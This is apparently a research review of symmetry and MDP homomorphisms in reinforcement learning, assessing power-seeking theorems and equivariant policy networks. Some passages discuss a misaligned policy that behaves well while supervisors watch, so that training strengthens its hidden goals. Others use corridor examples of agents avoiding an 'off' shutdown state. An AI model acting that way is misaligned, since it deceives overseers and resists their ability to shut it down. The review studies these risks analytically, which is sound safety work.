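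One reply is that training can only shape values where it provides feedback. Upbringing deals directly with robbery, but an agent may encounter situations for which training gave it no guidance. Krakovna and Kramar make this reply precise and supply the model of training that the original theorems lack. However, an agent generalises from what it has seen, so the goals compatible with its training aren't equally likely. The reply shows that good behaviour in training doesn't rule out bad goals, which is important for safety testing, but it doesn't show that most trained agents will have them.

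A better reply gives a reason why training would favour particular goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well, so if such a policy arises, training may strengthen its goals instead of removing them. This argument depends on evidence about what training reinforces, not on counting permutations.

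Tarsney accepts that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the claim that agents will seek power. In many situations, an agent's options can't even be ranked by power, so the tendency can't be used to predict what the agent will do. Tarsney argues that the prediction is more useful if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This narrows the claim to situations where power is unusually advantageous, but doesn't establish whether training would produce an agent willing to take such an opportunity.

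### Reward and what the agent pursues

Turner has also warned against treating the reward function as the agent's goal. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goal. In many training methods, reward determines how the network's weights change. This affects how the network behaves in new situations, but it doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward there. Turner has since called the theorems about optimal policies correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, on the grounds that real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals.

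The counting theorem still holds despite this warning, because it treats the reward only as a setting of the training procedure. But to apply it, one has to show that permuting the reward changes what the trained agent does, and one can no longer do this by assuming that the agent maximises the reward it was given. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

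The relabelling result also holds, and it requires no assumptions about goals. It applies to a learner that pursues reward, one that has picked up habits, and one that has learned nothing. For other permutations, the outcome depends on which rewards the learner actually received. In the Q-learning example with a reward of 5 in off and 10 in room A, most runs settle on off before the 10 has any effect on the choice at start.

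## Do ordinary trained agents respect the symmetries of their environments?

The relabelling result for learning algorithms describes many training runs taken together. It does not determine what a single trained network does in two states related by a symmetry. Researchers have studied this by comparing the network's internal activity and actions across the two states.

### Internal activity in a maze

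Halvagal and colleagues trained networks on a maze modelled on one used in a mouse study. To reach the goal, the agent must choose correctly at six forks in a row. A wrong turn leads into a part of the maze with matching branches, and a homomorphism merges the matching squares.

One network learned action values with DQN. The other learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts action probabilities directly and estimates values only as an aid. Both networks received top-down images of the maze, had the same layers up to the output, and learned to solve the maze.

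Halvagal and colleagues then recorded each layer's activity in every state, subtracted the average, and compared the patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the DQN network, states that the homomorphism merges had similar patterns, while states that merely shared a best action did not; the PPO network showed the reverse.

The two groupings overlap little. The homomorphism merges 2.4% of all pairs of states, while 30% of all pairs share a best action. Of the merged pairs, 62% also share a best action, and the rest have best actions with different names, as mirror-image states often do. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are merged, so the PPO network's grouping by action can't be a by-product of the homomorphism.

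DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from its current behaviour. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. In a smaller maze, SARSA grouped states as DQN did, so the grouping seems to come from learning values rather than from reusing old experience.

But a network that learns values might group states by value alone, and in this maze that grouping coincides with the homomorphism. An experiment could distinguish the two groupings using the corridor example. Suppose the off state gives a reward of 9 per step, room A gives 10 and every other state gives 0, with γ = 0.9. The off state and the corridor then both have a value of 90, but no homomorphism merges them because their rewards differ.

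The experiment also measures representations more than behaviour. If each state has a single best action, an optimal policy is equivariant, so the PPO network could act symmetrically in the maze without grouping equivalent states. Halvagal and colleagues did not test whether the activity patterns are equivariant and leave that to future work.

The effect was weaker in two harder environments, where mirror images stood in for a full homomorphism. In Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN and PPO networks both grouped states by action, but only DQN's activity was more similar for mirrored states than for random pairs. In the video game Pong, this difference was slight for DQN, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

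To look for practical consequences, Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then on another. Training on the first game raised DQN's average score on the second in five of six pairings, and PPO's in one. However, each average comes from only three runs, and most of DQN's gains were smaller than the spread between scores. The clearest gain was in Breakout after Space Invaders, from 4.15 to 5.45. The score in Pong after Space Invaders fell from 11.78 to 5.89, which they link to a change in the axis of reflection. But the axis also changes between Breakout and Pong, and DQN's score rose slightly there.

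They also described a small maze in words to Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, and compared its internal activity across starting points. States with the same best action had similar activity patterns regardless of how the prompt described the maze. States that the homomorphism merges had more similar patterns than other states at the same depth when the prompt presented the maze as a tree, but not when it listed the connections in random order. Both prompts describe the same environment, so its transition table alone can't predict which symmetries the model will represent.

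### Which lever will the agent pull?

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from games in which two partners must coordinate. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

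The usual method, self-play, trains an agent with a copy of itself. The pair learns to pull one of the nine better levers and earns 1. A separately trained pair also earns 1, but probably with a different lever. If each of the nine is equally likely, a player from one pair and a player from the other match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is 0.11. Over 30 training runs, self-play agents coordinated with their training partners but not with agents from other runs.

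Symmetry therefore predicts how often agents learn to pull each lever over many runs, but not which lever a particular agent learns to pull. No symmetry relates the tenth lever to the others, so the prediction that agents avoid it comes from its lower payoff.

When a single agent breaks such a tie, it doesn't reduce its reward, and some equivariant policy is always optimal. Two partners who choose independently can lose reward by breaking the tie differently, and there may be no optimal equivariant policy. If both treat the nine levers alike, they can earn at most 0.9, by pulling the tenth. Other-Play, the training method Hu and colleagues propose, finds this solution by pairing the agent with a copy of itself and using the game's symmetries to relabel the copy's states and actions at random.

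They also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players give each other hints about the colours and numbers of their cards, and permuting the five colours leaves the game unchanged. Each row of the table covers 12 agents with various network designs.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
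| self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents with nearly the same training score could thus be almost useless as partners. But colour symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the extra task, predicting whether a card is playable, uses no symmetry and helped more than Other-Play did. Some self-play conventions are arbitrary in other ways, such as using a colour hint to mean "discard your first card". In a small test with 20 people, the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with human partners and a self-play agent averaged 9.15.

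Agents that respect every symmetry may still have several conventions to choose from. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) trained Other-Play agents on a lever game with two rounds. After matching in the first round, partners can agree to repeat their choice or to switch, and neither rule favours a particular lever. In 320 runs, the agents split about equally between two incompatible kinds of policy. No relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch", so nobody could have predicted the even split from symmetry. In another lever game, most runs ended in the same kind of policy.

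The training setup can determine whether agents break symmetries at all. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) study a two-player game with three actions. The players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses each. If either player chooses the third action, they earn 1. Partners trained together can earn 2, but pairings across a large population of such agents average 0, because half of them match an agent that chooses the first action with one that chooses the second. This is less than the 1 they would earn by always choosing the third action.

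Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for spreading probability across actions. Forkel and colleagues prove that if the bonus is large enough, an idealised form of training reaches the same equivariant policy from every starting point. In the three-action game, runs stopped breaking the symmetry as the bonus weight increased from 1.0 to 1.2.

Above that threshold, a prediction about many runs also applies to each one. In Hanabi, agents trained separately with standard PPO and a larger bonus than usual coordinated almost perfectly with each other. But the shared policy may be bad. In the game Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all runs learn the same policy produced very poor play, even when the agents always took their most probable action.

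For competent training programs, a sample of one team's runs may be a good guide to runs of another team's code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents on Yokai using 22 versions of the training program, with eight runs of each. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly with their training partners. Among the rest, agents from different runs of one version scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. A sample of runs is a weaker guide to a single agent, because the scores formed several clusters, and in one version three of the eight agents were noticeably worse than the rest.

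### Rotating and renaming a task

A more direct test transforms the whole task and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes in the same way. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) does this for pushing a block to a target position and angle. Rotating the scene and the target together gives an equally difficult task. After training, an ordinary network that predicts the effects of pushes had an equivariance error of 0.51, compared with about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for a network with the symmetry built in. The ordinary network's predictions at one angle may therefore not carry over to another, even though the physics is the same.

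The simplest such test for language models is to change the names in a task. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. They then replaced every name of an object, action or property with a random string. The renamed task is isomorphic to the original, and conventional planning programs solve both equally well.

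| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The strongest model was nearly unaffected, though it generated much more reasoning text on the renamed tasks. In four of the eight types of task, it often recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random names. This recognition doesn't explain its success, because with random names it solved a net seven fewer tasks in those four types and seven fewer in the other four. These totals combine gains and losses. In a transport puzzle, for example, Gemini solved 30 tasks with the original names and 34 with random ones.

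Task success can also hide changes in individual decisions. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compared decisions by three smaller models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, in five games with hidden information. They measured how much probability moved from one action to another when they renamed the actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest shifts were 0.21 for Qwen, 0.38 for OLMo and 0.19 for Mistral, excluding one game with very few comparable decisions. Reversing the order of the options changed 21% of Qwen's decisions, 27% of OLMo's and 19% of Mistral's. Repeating the original prompts with different deals of the cards caused almost no change. Some of the changed decisions may have been between equally good actions, but on these figures a model's choice under one wording does not reliably predict its choice under another.

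An agent can pass such a test without playing well. In Leduc poker, reversing the order of the options didn't change Mistral's choices because it always chose the same action from a given set of options, whatever cards it held. In Liar's Dice, reversing the list of possible bids changed nearly all of Mistral's choices, and the new choice usually matched neither the old bid nor the old position in the list.

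A model's internal activity can be less sensitive to the names of actions than its choices are. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the researchers could read the model's beliefs about its opponent from its internal activity about equally well whether the actions had their usual letters, swapped letters or new ones. But the model put too much probability on the action called A, even after the researchers switched the order of the actions. So evidence that a network represents equivalent situations alike, such as the evidence from the maze, doesn't establish that it will act alike in them.

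### How language models break ties

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, studied choices between equally good options in matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, each pick one of two actions. Row wins the larger prize if the choices match, and Column wins it if they don't. In the symmetric version, swapping the two actions for both players leaves the game unchanged. Foster varied the letters that named the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them.

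Playing as Row with reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Qwen3.8 in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Anyone who had seen the prompt could therefore have predicted nearly every choice. Because each action came first in half the prompts, each received about half the choices overall, as it would have if the models had chosen at random.

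This bias mostly disappeared when the options differed in value. When Foster multiplied the base prize for matching on one action by eight instead of two, all six models, playing as Row, chose that action in at least 95% of replies. Nemotron was an exception when playing as Column, still choosing the first-listed action 95.5% of the time in the versions with unequal prizes. Names also affected choices when models answered without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was called Z than when it was called W.

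*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect in an AI shopping agent. The agent chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and about 65% of the time when little else distinguished the products.

The lever agents split between equivalent options because each run started afresh and nothing in the game distinguished the levers. The six language models in Foster's experiment all broke the same tie in the same way, even though they came from five companies. Symmetry suggests an even split, but neither sampling one model repeatedly nor comparing separately trained models would have produced one. The prompt breaks the game's symmetry by listing one action first. If the agent's observations define its state, as Turner proposes, then that order is part of the state, and swapping the actions while keeping the order in the prompt fixed is not a symmetry of the agent's problem.

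Shared habits of this kind can help models coordinate. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, asked more than 20 models to pick matching answers without communicating. The models often matched or outperformed people, and models from the same family agreed more often. The models did worse when the obvious answer depended on subtle cultural knowledge.

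More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Choosing the first option makes partners agree every time if they get the same list, but only one time in ten if each gets its own random order of ten options, which is no better than picking at random.

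## What happens when a symmetry is built into the policy?

Ordinary networks often act differently in mirrored or renamed versions of the same task. If designers know a symmetry in advance, they can restrict a network so it can represent only equivariant policies. The symmetry then holds for each trained network, not just for the distribution over many training runs.

### A layer that respects a mirror

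Neural networks consist largely of linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights W. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, require that transforming a layer's input has the same effect as transforming its output. If a transformation multiplies the input by a matrix L and the output by a matrix K, this means

KW = WL,

and the equation must hold for every transformation in the group.

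One of their test tasks was Cartpole, where the actions are to push the cart left or right. In the mirror image of a state, all positions and velocities change sign, and left and right swap. Suppose, to simplify, that the input is only the pole's angle x, which is positive when the pole leans right. The layer multiplies x by one weight to get a score for pushing left and by another to get a score for pushing right. Mirroring changes x to −x and must swap the two scores, so the two weights must be opposites, such as −1 for left and 1 for right.

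We can also find such weights by averaging. Take any two weights, say 1 for left and 3 for right. Their mirror image has both signs reversed and the two weights swapped, which gives −3 for left and −1 for right. The average of the two versions is −1 for left and 1 for right, which satisfies the constraint. For a group of n transformations, the general formula is

S(W) = (1/n) Σ K⁻¹WL,

where the sum runs over the group. Weights that already satisfy the constraint stay the same.

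Suppose the network makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its score. With these weights, it pushes right with probability 0.88 at x = 1 and left with probability 0.88 at x = −1. At x = 0, it pushes in each direction with probability 0.5.

Because the constraint is a set of linear equations, adding or scaling solutions gives further solutions. van der Pol and colleagues average many random matrices over the group, extract a basis V₁, V₂, … from the results, and write the layer as

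W = c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + …

Training changes only the coefficients. In the simplified example there is one coefficient c, and the weights are −c and c. If c is negative, the agent pushes the wrong way, but it makes the same mistake on both sides. The policy is symmetric whatever the coefficients are, so it is symmetric before training, after every update, and even if the designers got the reward wrong.

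When a network has the symmetry built in, everything it learns from poles that lean right also applies to poles that lean left, even if the training data contain none. But the network couldn't learn to push right in both cases, even if the reward favoured it, because its probabilities of pushing right in state x and in its mirror image −x always add up to 1.

A stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant, provided that the nonlinear functions between the layers are too. Van der Pol and colleagues let the transformations permute the units of the hidden layers, since applying the same function to every unit gives the same result before or after a permutation. Transformations that change the units' signs can break equivariance. For example, a common function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it sends 2 to 2 but −2 to 0 instead of −2.

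### From Cartpole to robot arms

van der Pol and colleagues compared equivariant networks with ordinary ones on Cartpole, Pong and a small grid in which a predator chases its prey. They ran 15 to 25 training runs per task, and the equivariant networks learned faster on all three. In Pong they also learned faster than ordinary networks that trained on mirrored copies of the data. In Breakout, the difference was much smaller.

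Some of the differences in learning speed may have causes other than symmetry. As a control, van der Pol and colleagues built networks from random basis matrices and from basis matrices chosen to violate the symmetry. Both kinds learned more slowly than the equivariant networks, but on Cartpole and Pong the networks that violated the symmetry learned faster than the random ones, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

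The gains were more striking in simulated robotics. In *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, a robot arm receives depth images taken from above and has to pull blocks together, pick up objects or open a drawer. It gets a reward only when it succeeds. Turning the scene and the arm's horizontal movements by the same angle leaves the task unchanged. One equivariant network solved all three tasks, while ordinary networks with similar numbers of weights failed at picking and drawer opening, even when trained on extra rotated copies of the data. The gap was large, though each result averages only four runs.

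Another of the paper's experiments tests the symmetry more directly. The agents trained with the objects always in one orientation and then faced random orientations, where only the equivariant agent succeeded. The built-in symmetry covers at most eight orientations, because the network approximates continuous rotation with 45-degree turns. The agent's success at the angles in between comes from ordinary generalisation.

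*Equivariant Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts the same approach to robots that learn from a fixed dataset, and *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) adapts it to drones.

### Learning the homomorphism

All these designers had to know the symmetry, but a second line of work trains a network to find a homomorphism from experience. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, van der Pol and Oliehoek (2020) train a map from observations to abstract states. Taking an action and then applying the map should give the same abstract state as applying the map and then taking the matching abstract action. They prove that, for a deterministic MDP, the map is a homomorphism if the training loss reaches zero. The agent can then plan in the abstract model, translate the plan into actions in the original environment, and replan when the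 goal moves.

*Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, as in robotics. Many algorithms for these problems improve a policy by following the gradient of its expected return. The paper proves that the gradient calculated in the abstract MDP equals the gradient in the original, so an agent can use both estimates while it is still learning the map.

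That result covers deterministic policies and requires an action map that is locally invertible, so it can rename actions but can't merge a continuous range of them. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by proving the result for stochastic policies. Its example is a car that has to climb out of a valley whose shape is the same all along its length. Driving along the valley doesn't help the car get out, so an abstract action only needs to describe movement across it. On this task and on rotating cylinders and ellipsoids, the stochastic method did better than the deterministic one.

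On 14 standard control tasks with camera images, with 10 runs each, the method improved slightly on the best existing one. The gains were clearest on tasks with an obvious symmetry, such as Cartpole and pendulum swing-up. On complex running tasks, the method matched the existing one or did slightly worse. In the pendulum task, the learned map assigned nearly the same abstract action to mirror-image state-action pairs, although the network was given no information about the symmetry.

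A learned map gives a weaker guarantee than a constrained layer, because the loss never quite reaches zero and measures errors only on the states in the data. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that penalizing violations of learned transformations leads to an approximation of the true symmetry, assuming that a true symmetry exists, that the network can represent it and that the penalty is strong enough.

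Homomorphisms that don't come from symmetries are also used. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) considers an agent that observes each state several steps late. To act well, the agent must combine the last state it observed with all the actions it has taken since. In the two-by-two grid, with four states and four actions, a three-step delay gives 4 × 4³ = 256 combinations. If the transitions are deterministic, each combination determines the present state, so a homomorphism merges the 256 combinations into at most four. If the transitions are random, the merger is only approximate, and Lee and colleagues use Ravindran and Barto's bound on the loss.

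### How much experience does a symmetry save?

*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* bounds the number of episodes in which a learner's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. For episodes of H steps, a standard result puts this number, with probability at least 1 − δ and ignoring logarithmic factors, at no more than about

H² · C · (number of state-action pairs) · ln(1/δ) / ε²,

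where C is the largest number of states that can follow any state-action pair. If the learner works in the quotient MDP, we can use the quotient's smaller numbers instead. This step is sound. The paper then calculates the quotient's size by dividing the numbers of states, actions and possible next states by the sizes of their orbits. It gives a lower bound with the same reductions for states and actions.

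The formula for the quotient's size works when every orbit is the same size and the symmetry does not change the actions. An example is a ring of N positions with a single goal, where the symmetry shifts everything round the ring. The shifts change every state but leave actions such as "two steps clockwise" the same, so the bound falls by a factor of N.

The formula fails on the two-by-two grid. The reflection swaps s2 with s3 but leaves s1 and s4 in place, so the orbits differ in size.

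| | Original | Divided by orbit size 2 | Actual quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| states | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| state-action pairs | 16 | 4 | 8 |

The second row shows a separate error. Halving both the states and the actions divides the number of pairs by four, but a group with two members can put at most two pairs in an orbit. By Burnside's lemma, the number of orbits is the average number of elements that a member of the group leaves in place. The identity leaves all four states in place and the reflection leaves two, so there are (4 + 2)/2 = 3 orbits of states. For pairs, the count is (16 + 0)/2 = 8.

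The first error becomes unimportant in large grids. A 100 by 100 grid has 5,050 orbits of states, and the formula gives 5,000. The second error doesn't shrink, and the formula still gives half the true number of pairs.

In the paper's experiments, a symmetry-aware learner needed far fewer steps on large rings, but the reduction didn't follow the bound. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Positions in the ring | Ordinary learner | Symmetry-aware learner | Ratio |
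|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 485 | 405 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

If each learner's needs were proportional to its bound, the ratio would equal the number of positions. The bound describes the worst case for a learner that keeps a table of estimates. These learners instead used neural networks, which can generalise between positions on their own until the problem becomes too hard.

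The symmetry-aware learner on the ring was an ordinary network, but before each episode the program shifted the ring so that the goal was always in the same place. This technique, canonicalisation, replaces every state with a standard member of its orbit. On a 5×5×5 Rubik's cube, an ordinary network solved 43% of scrambled cubes, a network with canonicalisation solved 84%, and an equivariant network solved 81%. On the smallest cube, all three networks solved every scrambled cube.

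### Choosing a side at a symmetric state

The states that break the orbit formula also limit equivariant policies. At s1 in the grid, an equivariant network must assign equal probability to up and right, so neither action can have probability 1. The quadrotor paper's claim that the optimal policy is equivariant in continuous time therefore needs the earlier qualification about ties.

For networks that choose among a list of actions, the equal split does little harm, because the agent picks up or right at random and reaches the goal just as quickly either way. Canonicalisation avoids the split because s1 is its own standard version, so the network can always go up from there. Its policy is equivariant everywhere else.

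Continuous actions are harder to handle. In *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, the network outputs an average movement and a spread around it. If the scene looks the same after a quarter turn, the average horizontal movement must be zero. If a robot faces an obstacle directly ahead, with equally good routes to the left and right, a mirror-equivariant policy of this kind must centre its movements on going straight ahead, into the obstacle. A policy that could put half its probability on each side would help, but a larger network or more training would not.

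### When the assumed symmetry is false

A false symmetry can prevent an agent from ever learning the right behaviour. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the smallest error that a network with a false symmetry built in can make. If the network must give the same label to every input in an orbit, it does best by giving each orbit its most common label, so its error rate is at least the total probability of the inputs with other labels. For example, if two mirror-image inputs occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 and need different labels, the error rate is at least 0.3. When the output is a number, the smallest possible mean squared error is the variance of the correct answers within each orbit, averaged across orbits.

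Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot controlled by a network with left-right mirror symmetry built in. One task, stacking a triangle on a cube, has the symmetry. The other, pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, doesn't, because the mirror image of a correct move is a mistake. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking tasks, the network can succeed at most 0.5 + 0.5c of the time. Its measured success rate closely followed this limit as c varied, while an ordinary network's stayed roughly constant.

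The paper also covers extrinsic symmetries, which turn every real input into one that never occurs. Building in such a symmetry sets no minimum on the error, but it can still make learning harder. In one experiment, the two sides of the robot's workspace were different shades of grey, so the symmetric network could in principle tell left from right. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

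Building a false symmetry into the policy can change whether the agent shuts down. In the earlier corridor example with rewards of 4 in off, 5 in room A and 0 in room B, an optimal agent enters the corridor, so the prediction of shutdown from a model that merges the rooms is wrong. If a designer assumes that the rooms are equivalent and builds the swap into the policy network, the agent can only choose between the rooms at random. The best policy that the network can represent then goes to off, and the merged model's prediction is correct for this agent.

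Here the transitions have the symmetry and only the rewards break it. The designer could avoid the problem by including the rooms' rewards in the network's input. Swapping the rooms would then swap those inputs too, and the network could learn to go to whichever room has the higher reward.

### Symmetries that hold only in places

Many environments are symmetric except in a few places. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies grids with fixed obstacles. The agent's input contains only its own position and the goal's, so rotating both by 90 degrees leaves the obstacles where they were and can put one in the agent's way.

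To measure the damage, they average the true rewards and transitions over the group, which gives an artificial MDP with perfect symmetry. For each state-action pair, let εᵣ be the difference between the true and averaged rewards, and let εₚ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and averaged transition probabilities. If V is the largest possible value, looking one step ahead in the averaged MDP produces an error of at most

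εᵣ + 2γVεₚ.

The optimal values in the two MDPs then differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest such error. An error at one obstacle can affect the values of distant states, because those values depend on what happens at the obstacle.

The bound is too loose to predict the actual error in the values. Suppose an obstacle blocks a move whose mirror image is free, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The averaged MDP gives the move an even chance of success, so εₚ is one half. The one-step error is at most 9 and the bound on the value error is 90, although no two values can differ by more than 10.

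Their remedy uses two networks that predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the symmetry is probably broken, and the agent switches from an equivariant policy to an unconstrained one. If the switch were always right, the method's optimal values would be correct. Earlier methods by Finzi and colleagues and by Park and colleagues instead loosen the symmetry everywhere.

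In grids without obstacles, Chang and colleagues' new method performed as well as a fully equivariant agent. As they added obstacles, the fully equivariant agent's performance fell fastest, while the new method continued to do well. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given position and angle, training became unstable or collapsed with either strict symmetry or Park and colleagues' approximate version, but the new method still worked.

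It did not perform best on every task. A strictly symmetric policy got the highest final score on a swimming robot, whose symmetry is nearly exact, and an ordinary agent finished slightly ahead on a hopping robot. The extra networks also slow training. If something breaks the symmetry everywhere, as gravity can, the agent mostly uses its unconstrained policy and gains little.

The switch also weakens our predictions. The agent is sure to behave equivalently in two equivalent states only if it uses the equivariant policy in both. Since the agent learns when to switch, we have to check whether it does so after training.

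### What a forecaster can use

If a policy is equivariant under an automorphism that maps state s to f(s), its behaviour from s determines its behaviour from f(s). Every history from s has the same probability as the relabelled history from f(s), by the same step-by-step argument as for relabelled learners.

The proof doesn't depend on rewards, so it applies to an agent with the wrong goal, a badly trained agent or an untrained one. If the rewards are symmetric too, the policy earns the same expected return from both states, as *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024) notes.

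Building a symmetry into a policy can reduce the amount of safety testing needed. Suppose a robot's policy is exactly equivariant under quarter turns, and the physics and layout of its workspace have the same symmetry. If the robot drops a block in 2% of trials from one starting position, it also does so in 2% of trials from the three positions reached by quarter turns. Any dangerous behaviour that testers overlook in one position also occurs in the other three.

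But the symmetry doesn't determine how an agent chooses between options that aren't equivalent. In the corridor example, suppose a network scores each possible next state, so that swapping the rooms permutes its outputs in the same way in every state. With this symmetry built in, the agent goes to the two rooms equally often, but how often it enters the off state depends on training.

If the symmetry exchanges off with the agent's other options, it does determine how often the agent shuts down. In the earlier environment with ten interchangeable absorbing states, including off, an agent with all their permutations built in must choose each state with probability 1/10. It therefore avoids off nine times out of ten, whatever its training, but it is useless because it can't learn to prefer any state. If the designer adds the ten rewards to its input, the agent can learn to pick the state with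 the highest reward. The 1/10 is then only an average over all the ways of assigning those rewards to the states, and how often the agent shuts down depends on which assignments it is given.
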